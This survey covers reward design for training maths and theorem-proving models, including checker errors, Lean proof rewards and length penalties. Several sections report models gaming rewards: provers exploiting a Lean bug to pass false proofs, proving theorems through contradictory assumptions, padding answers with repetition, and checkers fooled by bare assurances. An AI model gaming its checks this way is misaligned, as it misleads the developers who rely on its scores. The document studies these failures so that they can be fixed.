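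Training a model specifically to check answers seems to make it more likely to reject them. For *VerifyBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label responses to 3,989 questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. Trained checkers were the most accurate but missed valid answers in unusual forms. General-purpose models recognised more of these but were more likely to accept wrong answers. One trained checker scored 89.1% overall, with 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. If the four subjects count equally, its maths score was only about 79%.

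### When the reference answer is wrong

Most of these audits assume the reference answer is correct, so they miss errors in it. Xin's rewrites start from the reference answer, and GPT-4o compared responses with it. Similarly, a proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and maths questions, describes a filter for wrong reference answers. One language model solved each question once, and another judged whether the result matched the stored answer. About 80% of the questions matched. The rest got four new attempts, and the developers accepted another 8% because at least one attempt matched. The remaining 12% or so must include both wrong reference answers and problems that were too hard for the solver, so dropping them all would remove some of the most difficult correct problems.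 ByteDance avoided part of this loss by sending suspicious cases to human experts.

A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined a dataset that other researchers had built to contain only wrong reference answers, by collecting a model's answers and keeping those that didn't match the original reference. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and in 9.0% of cases the original reference had left some out. After also accounting for matches the checker had missed, they removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers. Both percentages are shares of answers already labelled wrong, so they don't estimate how many reference answers are faulty in general.

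Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, with the wrong answers as references. Accuracy on maths benchmarks was 9.8 points lower than with correct references, and 1.5 points lower when only 10% of the references were wrong. The wrong references came from the model's own errors, so it already tended to write the answers that earned the reward. Moya and colleagues' theory requires this tendency for accepted errors to spread.

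### Mistakes that come in groups

The simplest analysis of J also assumes that a checker's mistakes are independent of one another. The responses in a GRPO group all answer the same problem, often in the same form, so a checker that can't read one of them may fail on the others too. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this in 24,998 groups of eight responses written by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that a checker gets either the whole group wrong or none of it. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective group size:

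8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

On this measure, eight responses carry as much information about the checker's errors as fewer than two independent ones.

The correlation was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for roots, but only 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces and about zero for answers with units. Stray spaces and punctuation caused most of the false negatives in Xin's first audit, but here they seem to affect responses one at a time. Rejecting isolated responses pushes the model away from one way of writing the answer, whereas rejecting all eight produces no update.

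The 0.53 probably overstates how much the checkers' own errors cluster. Xin warns that it may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. Xin computed it from the checkers' verdicts alone, without the human labels collected for another part of the study, and a verdict doesn't show whether a rejected response was actually correct. A problem that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts could therefore look like a cluster of checker errors.

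### From a fixed set to a model in training

An audit is useful for finding the direction and cause of an error. A developer who reads Xin's results can strip full stops or tighten a tolerance before training starts. But the audit can't show whether a model would encounter that error during training.

Auditors can test a checker on bad answers that they guess a model might try. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including lone symbols, gibberish and assurances that the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of the assurances. Two checkers from the xVerify family, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any main kind.

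The team had also trained its own checker. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, training raised the checker's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the checker also became easier to fool, accepting 35.0% of worthless answers with a misleading opening, up from 21.7%. The team chose its test patterns after seeing a model fool this checker during training. An auditor without that experience might never have thought to try a single opening brace.

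Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed test sets. They cite a checker without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. Nobody has yet directly measured whether checkers with reference answers deteriorate like this during reinforcement learning. A better score on a fixed set may also bring little benefit in training. One xVerify model classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model's results by only 0.8 points.

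## Rewards for proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so developers ask the model either for a proof in a formal language, which a program can check, or for a proof in prose, which a language model grades.

### How Lean turns a proof into a reward

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A proof in Lean is a program of the kind its theorem specifies. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P paired with a proof of Q and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the function does what the theorem requires. Writing such functions by hand is tedious, so users mostly write tactics, short commands that construct them piece by piece.

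*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a theorem prover with GRPO. In each iteration, the model wrote 32 proofs of each of 256 theorems, and each proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Lean doesn't have to find an answer or recognise different ways of writing it, so it avoids the parsing mistakes of rule-based answer checkers. But a proof with a sound idea and one mistyped command also earns 0, which makes rewards scarce on hard theorems. DeepSeek therefore trained only on theorems that were challenging but solvable by the starting model.

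The company also used an extra reward term, called a "consistency reward", early in training because the model would plan a proof as a series of smaller results, then write a proof that ignored the plan. The term penalised proofs that left out any of the planned results. Ren and colleagues say this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures.

### AlphaProof

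Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game played one tactic at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that takes what remains to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A search program runs the tactics in Lean and mostly explores the promising branches.

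Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof scores higher. When a tactic splits the goal into independent subgoals, only the longest branch counts. Suppose a proof needs eight more tactics. Splitting the goal into branches of four and four gives a score of −4, while splitting it into seven and one gives −7. Adding up the branches would give −8 both times. The rule therefore favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

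AlphaProof discards failed attempts, unlike GRPO, which makes failed responses less likely. AlphaProof trains its network to reproduce the tactics in proofs that Lean has verified and to predict how long those proofs are.

The system needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem several times, producing about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong. When Lean experts judged one translation of each of 50 olympiad problems, they accepted 60% overall but only a third of those in combinatorics.

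Hubert and colleagues kept the mistranslated statements because they are still formal problems. AlphaProof is randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement, so it can learn from a false one by disproving it, after which the system retires the statement. In a system that only rewards proofs, every attempt at a false statement scores 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and trains on them before trying again. This training took two to three days for each problem it solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems and a separate system solved the geometry problem, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so these results didn't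 depend on the automatic translator.

Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This method can check answers without a reference answer, but only when the prover is strong enough to prove or disprove them.

Later provers have used Lean's feedback more directly. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2026) describes a model trained to correct its own proofs using the error messages from Lean's compiler. The model solved 86 problems from PutnamBench, a set drawn from an American university competition, with 184 attempts at each. DeepSeek had reported 49 for its much larger prover, with 1,024 attempts.

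### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement says what the original problem meant.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its shortest period, N, is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. The task is to prove that at least n shorter words have a certain property. The Lean version expressed "shortest period" as two assumptions:

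- Shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged.
- For every natural number N′ smaller than N, shifting the word by N′ places changes it.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so 0 is smaller than N and the second assumption applies to 0. Under that assumption, shifting the word by 0 places must change it. But a shift of 0 changes nothing, so the assumptions contradict each other.

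Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove the theorem in a few lines without mentioning the shorter words. The same lines would also prove that no such words exist. The proof is valid, so the kernel correctly accepts it, and a training system would give it the full reward. This is a false positive, as with answer checkers, and a model can learn to look for contradictory assumptions in other problems too. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the problem.

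Other mistakes make a solvable problem impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for whole numbers t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version used natural numbers, so 4 − 24 became 0 and P became 180. P is also 180 for every other t in the range, so the statement is false and no correct solution can earn the reward.

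DeepSeek's practice of keeping only theorems that the model can sometimes prove would remove the impossible statement. It might keep the contradictory one.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. The programs flag a risky operation, such as a division, unless Lean can prove from the assumptions that it is safe. They also look for contradictory assumptions and for values that make a theorem false.

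Across 13 benchmark versions with 10,318 problems, the programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The rest are warnings, and many problems appear in several versions, so neither count gives an error rate. DeepSeek's ProverBench has only 325 problems but accounts for 208 of the 398 proven findings, mostly because of axioms, which are facts that a file declares true without proof. A prover can cite an axiom to "prove" whatever the axiom asserts. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 proven findings among 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40.

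These programs can't detect a statement that is sound but differs from the original problem. The team tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known faults or corrections. The models caught about nine in ten errors, but at most 30% of the errors they reported were real. They were worst at spotting translations that changed the logic of a problem.

The faults raise some scores and lower others, so a single overall score can hide both effects. The team corrected 20 statements with proven faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Correcting another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered scores because some of its statements had been easier than the textbook problems they were based on.

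### Provers that found bugs

DeepSeek's prover also exploited a fault in Lean itself. Ren and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version could not. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, because the small model often used an unusual technique involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

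Within days, users of Lean's discussion forum had traced the technique to a bug. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that the model combined the technique with a search tactic that can leave a gap in a proof. Lean normally warns about such gaps, but in the version DeepSeek used, the combination suppressed the warning and the proof never reached the kernel, so the kernel itself made no mistake. At least three of the published proofs relied on this bug, including two of the small model's Putnam solutions. Rute notes that the standard command for listing a theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem by reporting that the theorem didn't exist.

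DeepSeek did not publish its training records, so it isn't certain that proofs using the bug earned rewards during training. It seems likely, because the small model used the technique often and the large one never did. Another participant in the discussion advised developers to train with the strictest available check, because a model that happens to find a bug will keep using it.

Gittis (2025), who was training a prover independently, reported a second case in *Potential tactic bug*. The model's score on miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, had jumped to 99.83%, and every proof used the same bug. A score that high was an obvious warning, but the false proofs in DeepSeek's results were few enough to be mistaken for progress.

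The kernel can also be wrong. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting any theorem. The program had to run alongside the kernel, where it could already do similar damage in simpler ways. Days later, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, exposed another kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, someone working with AI assistance published the formal disproof, and Lean accepted it. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

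These cases show that a model can trick a proof checker, contrary to an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi cite. But bugs in a checker are easier to deal with than a flawed reward model. Once someone finds a bug, the developers can fix it for everyone, and rerunning the old proofs shows which ones depended on it. Lean's developers also recommend checking proofs that may be dishonest with a separate tool, comparator, which the bug in the release notes did not affect.

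### When two statements say the same thing

Fixing Lean doesn't help when a problem has been mistranslated into it. If a trusted Lean version of the problem exists, a program can compare the new translation with it. Checking whether a prover can derive each statement from the other can accept wrong translations, because any two true statements imply each other. For example, a prover can show that "5 is a prime number" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other by proving each one separately. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs of unrelated statements, so the test gets worse as provers improve.

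DeepMind used a test of this kind to improve AlphaProof's translator. It had a version of AlphaProof with little computing power try to prove that each new translation equalled an expert's, and trained the translator on those that passed. In Lean, any two statements that can be proved can also be proved equal, so the test has the same weakness. The limited computing power probably reduced the harm, since a weak prover can rarely prove two hard olympiad problems.

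Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, instead restrict how one statement may be turned into the other. They allow only four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic
- rewriting with an equation or equivalence from Lean's library
- changing variables
- weakening a statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion

A chain of such steps must lead from each statement to the other. Their program then checks that the finished proof used the statement it started from.

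On a test set of 1,303 pairs, the program accepted no pair that differed in meaning and recognised 65.6% of the matching pairs. An earlier method, BEq+, recognised 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were real matches. On 100 mismatched pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and the program accepted none.

Li and colleagues also let a language model write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, it proved that the two statements implied each other in about two in five mismatched pairs. When they accepted only proofs built from the permitted steps, none of the 104 mismatched pairs passed, while 81.1% of the matching pairs passed under the best prompt.

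Researchers often use such tests as rewards for training translators. A translator would still lose the reward for about one in five faithful translations, and it could learn to copy the style of the reference. The test also inherits any mistake in the reference, and most problems have no trusted Lean version to use as a reference. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole textbooks into Lean, relies on a human expert to approve each statement used in its evaluation. It does not treat model reviewers as a guarantee, because they can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement.

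### Grading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, and a model that does the same does not need to translate its proofs into Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to grade prose proofs and another to write them.

The grader, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. DeepSeek had mathematicians score a set of proofs and rewarded the verifier for matching them:

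R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. This reward alone has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0.5, the verifier gets full marks for saying 0.5 even if it invented the error that it used to justify the score. DeepSeek therefore trained a further checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The verifier's full reward is

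R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the verifier followed the required layout, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented reason earns little or no reward. With this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than new human ratings would be.

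The proof-writing model must produce a proof and then an assessment of its own proof in the verifier's format. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, calculated as R_score × R_meta with the verifier's score as the standard. The table shows the result when the layout is right and the meta-verifier is satisfied:

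| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The formula is meant to stop the model from presenting a flawed proof as complete. On a problem where every attempt fails, admitting the failure earns more than falsely claiming success, so GRPO can still teach honesty. The weights also prevent honesty from making up for a flawed proof. A rigorous proof earns at least 0.76 however badly the model assesses it, while a proof scored 0.5 earns at most 0.62. The model earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it submits the proof.

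To help the verifier keep up as the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek ran it many times on difficult proofs and retrained it with the combined verdicts as new labels. Using a lot of compute at test time, the resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

These results show that the reward can support a very strong prover, but not how often the verifier accepted flawed proofs during training. Every judgement comes from a language model trained on a limited set of human scores, and the writer and the verifier share much of their training. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models judge proofs almost as well as people do but may be worse at judging their own. It also says that reliable grading needs the strongest models, which cost too much to use at scale, and its own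 benchmark of proof quality uses only problems with known final answers. A reward that has to grade millions of proofs faces the same cost.

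## Experiments with bonuses and penalties added to correctness

Most maths training rewards a correct final answer, and many developers add bonuses or penalties for how the model writes. None of those described below has the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so any of them can alter what the model learns. Researchers have tested several by training models with and without each one, mostly models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

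### Format bonuses

If DeepSeek's two rewards for R1-Zero are worth 1 each, the four kinds of response earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. A smaller format bonus changes the advantages much less:

| Response | Advantage, correctness only | With a bonus of 0.2 | With a bonus of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with tags | +1 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| Correct, without tags | +1 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong, with tags | −1 | −0.78 | 0 |
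| Wrong, without tags | −1 | −1.18 | −1.41 |

A bonus of 0.2 keeps most of the original signal, but with a bonus of 1, GRPO no longer lowers the probability of the wrong response that has tags.

When a group has no correct response, even a small format bonus determines all the advantages, so the model learns only the format from that group. Such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct response. The distortion ends when every response has the tags, so its total effect depends on how quickly the model learns to include them.

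Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, found that models learn formats quickly and that counting tags is enough to teach them. They mixed 13 prompt templates in one training run. Some called for reasoning between tags, some called for a separate section that checks the work, and others left the layout open. Each template had its own format reward between 0 and 1, such as a quarter of a point for each of four required elements. A missing or duplicated tag earned nothing, but the code did not check the order of the tags because the models got it right without being told.

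Lu and colleagues then removed the format rewards and kept the templates. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was lower throughout and collapsed after about 1,500 steps, while the version with format rewards kept improving for more than 2,000. Without the rewards, the model mostly ignored the templates and wrote in its usual style. The format rewards therefore seem to have helped by keeping the responses varied. This may not carry over to an ordinary run with a single template, where a format bonus makes responses more alike. The comparison also appears to rest on one run of each kind, since the reported margins of error come from testing a trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

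Models sometimes keep writing gibberish after the boxed answer, so another format rule from Lu and colleagues gave the format point only if no more than 70 characters followed the last box. The rule caused early collapse and substantially worse performance, although they give no figures. They attribute this to rules that restrict the model too tightly, and advise adding up simple points instead of writing complicated conditions.

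The rule's incentives suggest how this could happen. Seventy characters is roughly a dozen words, so a model loses the format point if it boxes an answer and then checks it in two sentences. If that point is worth as much as a correct answer, a correct response with such a check earns no more than a wrong one that stops at the box. The model could also write any amount after the first box and recover the point by boxing the answer again, because the code uses only the last box.

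Some developers go further and give no credit to a correct answer in the wrong format. This matters most for base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time but boxes its answer only one time in ten. If the two are independent, a strict checker accepts 5% of its responses, and two-thirds of groups of eight contain no rewarded response. A checker that could find the answer anywhere in the text would provide a useful signal for almost every group.

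*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares ten base models from several families and reports that rigid format rules, such as requiring a box, restrict exploration in models that initially follow instructions poorly. It also notes that most attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results used the Qwen2.5 series, whose base models already follow instructions well. All three models that Lu and colleagues trained also come from Qwen or build on it, so models from other families may learn the format more slowly than theirs did.

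### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek adds its language reward, the share of words in the intended language, directly to the rest of the reward. If 100 of the 2,000 words of reasoning on an English problem are Chinese, the language reward is 0.95 instead of 1. This 0.05 difference is small compared with the 1 point for a correct answer. In a group of two correct and two wrong responses, if only one correct response mixes languages at this rate, it gets an advantage of +0.95 and the other correct response gets +1.05.

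The language-mixing term matters far more when all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. If four correct responses earn 2, 2, 2 and 1.95, the one that mixes languages gets −1.73 after normalization, the same as one wrong answer among three correct ones. A developer can therefore give the term a low weight and still expect it to work, because in many training groups nothing else differs.

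DeepSeek tested the language-consistency term on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With the term, the model kept to one language throughout training. Without it, the model mixed languages more as training went on. Maths accuracy stayed about the same and programming accuracy fell slightly. That is a small loss compared with those from other added terms, though a test on one small model is weak evidence about the loss at R1's full size. The term only counts words, so it can't distinguish clear English from muddled English.

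### Responses that grow too long

A correctness reward doesn't directly reward or penalize length, but response length often changes during training. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate a reasoning model's long solutions, then used Proximal Policy Optimization with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' responses grew until many reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens before giving an answer. Training accuracy declined and at some points fell almost to zero.

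The share of responses over the limit eventually levelled off below 100%. An unfinished response gets zero reward, and normalising the rewards turns that zero into a penalty whenever other responses get a positive reward. The limit therefore acts as a hidden length penalty, but in these runs it took effect too late to prevent the damage.

Yeo and colleagues replaced the plain reward with one that depends on length as well as correctness. Among correct responses, shorter ones earn more. Among wrong responses, shorter ones lose more, which is meant to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right. Between zero length and the limit, the reward follows half a cosine wave:

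R(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L) (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

L is the length of the response and L_max is the limit. The developer chooses r_0, the reward at zero length, and r_L, the reward at the limit, separately for correct and wrong responses. A response that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty. As an illustration, suppose a correct answer earns 2 at zero length and 1 at the limit, and a wrong one earns −1 and 0:

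| Length | Correct response | Wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the limit | 1.85 | −0.85 |
| Half of the limit | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Three-quarters of the limit | 1.15 | −0.15 |

On the Llama model, this reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier and improved results on several benchmarks. The outcome depended heavily on the reward's four values. When the reward for a correct answer rose with length, responses became extremely long. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened them. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as trained risk aversion, in which the model learns how confident it has to be before it stops and answers.

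With the same number of training samples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues think a model needs more training to make use of a higher limit.

With enough training, the model exploited the cosine reward by repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions instead of learning to solve them. The table shows why repetition could be rewarded. If three wrong responses earn −0.85, −0.50 and −0.15, GRPO would give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. (Yeo and colleagues used a different algorithm, but the incentive is the same.) The reward depends on token count, so filler raises it as much as reasoning does. The model also used "alternatively" less often, a word Yeo and colleagues had been counting as a sign that it was trying a different approach.

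They dealt with the repetition by penalising repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens that have already appeared. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response. This makes sense because a single deduction for the whole response also discourages the sound steps before the repetition began. Standard GRPO has only one advantage per response, so it would need modifying to penalise individual tokens.

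Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, found repetition with a different cause in a 14-billion-parameter model. They suspected that their supervised training examples lacked a clear end-of-text signal. For the last 140 training steps, they replaced their length term with a reward of −1.5 for repeated n-grams. Between the first and last stages of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that solved AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.9% to 65.0%, and the average response shrank from 8,790 to 8,267 tokens. They also trained the model on harder problems between those stages, so these changes can't all be attributed to the penalty.

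### Responses that shrink too far

Developers also add length terms to the reward because long responses take more compute. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO using a correctness reward with supervised training on Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 39.3% with GRPO and 34.4% with supervised training, but the GRPO responses were 44% longer.

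One way to shorten them is the term that Moonshot AI added to the correctness reward for Kimi k1.5. It compares each response with the others in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, so λ runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response gets λ as a bonus or penalty, but a wrong one gets it only when λ is negative, so no wrong answer earns a bonus for being short.

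This safeguard doesn't cover problems where every response is wrong. Suppose four wrong responses to a hard problem have 100, 300, 500 and 900 tokens. Their length terms are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Correctness alone would produce no update for this group, but the length term trains the model to avoid the longest attempt, even though a hard problem may need more working. Each round of training can then make the responses shorter and the problem less likely to be solved, so that length is again the only difference between responses in the next round.

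Wang and colleagues found that adding such terms often caused what they call length collapse, where the responses shrink drastically while the reward still rises. In other runs, using a penalty that varied with the difficulty of the problem, the reward and the length both fell sharply. The table gives average accuracy and length over the five benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Tokens |
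| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 | 15.9% | 697 |
| Plus cosine term | 33.7% | 463 | 9.5% | 9 |
| Plus Moonshot's term | 35.9% | 424 | 13.3% | 98 |
| Conciseness paid only if correct | 42.5% | 597 | 16.4% | 425 |

A nine-token response has room for little more than an answer box. This Llama model scored 25.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, about the same as random guessing.

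The cosine term had steadied a Llama-3.1-8B model for Yeo and colleagues, but it cut the responses of Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B model to nine tokens. Yeo and colleagues began with a model that already wrote long solutions and was likely to overrun the limit, while Wang and colleagues began with a supervised model whose responses averaged 633 tokens. The training algorithms also differed, and the reward values may have too. Because the same length term can correct one model and ruin another, a developer can't safely copy the formula without checking how long the model's responses already are.

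Wang and colleagues' remedy pays for conciseness only when the answer is right:

R = R_o × [1 + α c (s + d)]

R_o is the correctness reward, either 1 or 0. The conciseness score c, from 0.1 to 1, comes from a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to rate solutions for repetition, irrelevant steps and length. The weight s falls from 1 to about 0.37 during training. The weight d rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of correct solutions in the group, so conciseness counts for more on easier problems. The constant α was 1 for Qwen and 0.5 for the other models.

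At the start of training with α at 1, s + d is about 2.65 if half the group is correct. A correct response with a conciseness score of 0.8 then earns 3.12, one with a score of 0.3 earns 1.79, and every wrong response earns 0. Because of the multiplication, a short wrong answer can never score higher than a long correct one, and a group with no correct answer produces no update, so the model isn't pushed towards brevity on problems it can't solve.

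When Wang and colleagues replaced the multiplication with a weighted sum, the correctness reward on their validation problems fell by 9.8%, which is the most direct evidence that how the terms are combined matters. Removing s and d while keeping the multiplication lowered it by 8.3%, so those two weights seem to matter nearly as much.

The evidence that Qwen became more accurate is weaker than the evidence that its responses became shorter. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.0% on the MATH test and from 39.2% to 37.7% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The average rose because of GPQA, which isn't a maths test, and AMC-23, where the increase from 42.5% to 55.0% is five more problems out of 40. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that their reward makes training less noisy, but in that proof the noise is lowest when the weight on conciseness is negative, and their method uses a positive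 weight.

Zhang and Zuo also pay for brevity only in correct responses, but with a formula instead of a reward model. They work out the average length of the correct responses in a group and how many standard deviations, z, each one is from that average. A correct response earns e^(−0.05z), so one that is a standard deviation longer than average earns about 0.95 and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 1.05. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and added their changes one after another:

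| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
| GRPO with the length term | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
| Plus larger updates on hard problems | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| Plus −1 for a wrong answer | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

The responses became about a quarter shorter with no loss of accuracy. The table has no row for GRPO without the length term, so it doesn't isolate the term's effect on accuracy. But Zhang and Zuo plotted that comparison on 27 hard validation problems, and the model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the length term.

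GRPO's normalisation magnifies the small 5% difference when every response is correct. Four correct responses of 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens earn rewards from 1.07 down to 0.94, which normalisation turns into advantages from +1.36 to −1.32. The model therefore gets a strong push towards brevity on easy problems, a weak one on problems it sometimes solves, and none on problems it never solves. This seems a sensible way to distribute the pressure, and a fixed length penalty would not achieve it.

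### When guessing pays

A checker that returns 1 or 0 gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is never worse. Even a random guess at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, earns a thousandth of a point on average.

To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer can give it 0 and charge a penalty k for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

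p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering starts to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if the model can avoid it by abstaining. Zhang and Zuo argue that their −1 penalty deters guesses because the expected reward is positive only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. But a response that gives up or reaches the length limit also earns −1, so guessing has a higher expected reward than giving up whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

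Their penalty coincided with better results. The share of attempts that solved AIME 2024 problems rose from 45.8% to 47.0%, and responses lengthened from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens. Zhang and Zuo think the model became more careful, but the penalty may instead have weakened the effect of length on the reward. Lowering the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 doubles the gap between correct and wrong responses but leaves the length differences unchanged. In a group of two correct and two wrong responses, where the correct ones are one standard deviation below and above their average length, the advantages of the correct ones change from +1.10 and +0.90 to +1.05 and +0.95, respectively. The penalty halves the effect of length in such groups, so one would expect longer and somewhat more accurate responses.

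Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two designs directly, though on factual questions and not maths. One reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other was +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, which puts the threshold at 50%. They trained models with GRPO and tested them on four sets of questions. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B without access to retrieved documents:

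| Reward | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| +1 / −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

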